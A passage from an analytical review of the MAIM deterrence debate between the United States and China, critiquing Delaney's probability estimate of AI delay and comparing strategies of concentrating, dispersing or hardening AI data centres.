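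Delaney calls the premises "largely independent". Multiplying the probabilities does not require independence, as long as each one is conditional on the premises before it. But the second and third premises depend on each other. As he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to respond forcefully. An attack would therefore suggest that China expected the United States to give way, and China might be right.

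Suppose that, before any attack, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. China attacks in 80 per cent of the cases in which the United States would back down and 30 per cent of those in which it would not. The chance of an attack is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 per cent, as in Delaney's estimate. But the United States backs down after 0.48 ÷ 0.60, or 80 per cent, of the attacks, which raises the final result from 25 to 34 per cent. If China were bad at judging American resolve, the result would stay near 25 per cent.

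The meaning of Delaney's 25 per cent figure is also unclear. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but by his own definition that delay has already happened once the second premise holds. The chance of reaching that point is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, while 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

Neither figure clearly includes the outcome MAIM's supporters want most. If fear of sabotage kept the United States from racing, China would have no reason to attack. Deterrence would have worked, but the second premise, read literally, would be false.

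One reader commenting on the review chose 90, 95 and 70 per cent and arrived at about 60 per cent for low-level sabotage, but warned that the three inputs were very highly correlated. This does not directly contradict Delaney, because low-level sabotage might cause less than six months of delay. Another reader doubted that Chinese leaders would ever be confident enough of the danger to risk a war. Because people disagree so much about the inputs, the estimate is more useful for showing where they disagree than for predicting what will happen.

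### Concentrate and disclose, or disperse and harden?

These arguments lead to quite different advice on how to build AI projects.

| Course | Layout and protection | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Large, remote sites without drastic hardening | Inspections and verified chip locations |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity | A public promise of restraint, but some sites concealed |
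| Denial and retaliation | Hardened sites | As little as possible |
| Early limits on computing | No clusters above an agreed size | Chip factories and data centres |

Under Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would make its own projects hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. Mazarr's two measures are in tension, because a government that hides and disperses its data centres while promising restraint may look as though it is preparing to break its promise.

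Wildeford and Delaney describe the third course, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its projects and conceal their progress. They don't clearly endorse it, but they call it risky and not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Abecassis prefers the last course in the table.

MAIM has more to do with sites than with training runs. A developer that ran fifty separate experiments in one remote building would be better protected against a fault in any single run, but its whole project would be just as open to a rival's attack. Off-site checkpoints are a bigger problem for MAIM, because they leave a rival with little to attack except the chips and buildings.

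One defender of MAIM, in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, accepted that technical progress might make projects less dependent on large sites. He suggested that states could still agree to keep their computing centralised and unhardened, or threaten to attack a large underground data centre if a rival began to build one. Under such an agreement, developers would have to give up the protection of multi-site training even once it became practical.

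Whether exposure makes war less likely depends on how likely a project is to be attacked and how likely an attack is to start a war, and nobody has measured either. Suppose a hardened project has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked in a given year, and an attack has a 30 per cent chance of starting a war because it must be severe to succeed. The yearly risk of war is then 1.5 per cent. If an exposed project has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, but an attack has only a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the risk is 1 per cent. Exposure is then safer, although the developer suffers four times as many attacks. If exposure raised the chance of attack to 40 per cent, the risk of war would be 2 per cent and hardening would be safer.

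Ukraine, the Emirates and Yandex all leaned towards dispersal or hardening after the recent strikes on data centres. They were responding to conventional wars, not a race for superintelligence, but their choices suggest that it would be hard to persuade a government to leave a vital project exposed once attacks had begun.

Patell and Guest suggest promises of restraint, which would work with either a single large training run or distributed development, if rivals believed them. Delaney raises the idea of making such promises more binding by building them into the AI systems themselves, so that the systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a system without that rule. He thinks the United States might be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

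Delaney recommends research on verification whichever course a government prefers, because such research keeps open the option of an agreement to pause or limit AI development. Whether a country concentrates or disperses its AI projects affects how useful that research will be, because dispersing them for protection also makes it harder for the country to prove later that it has stopped.
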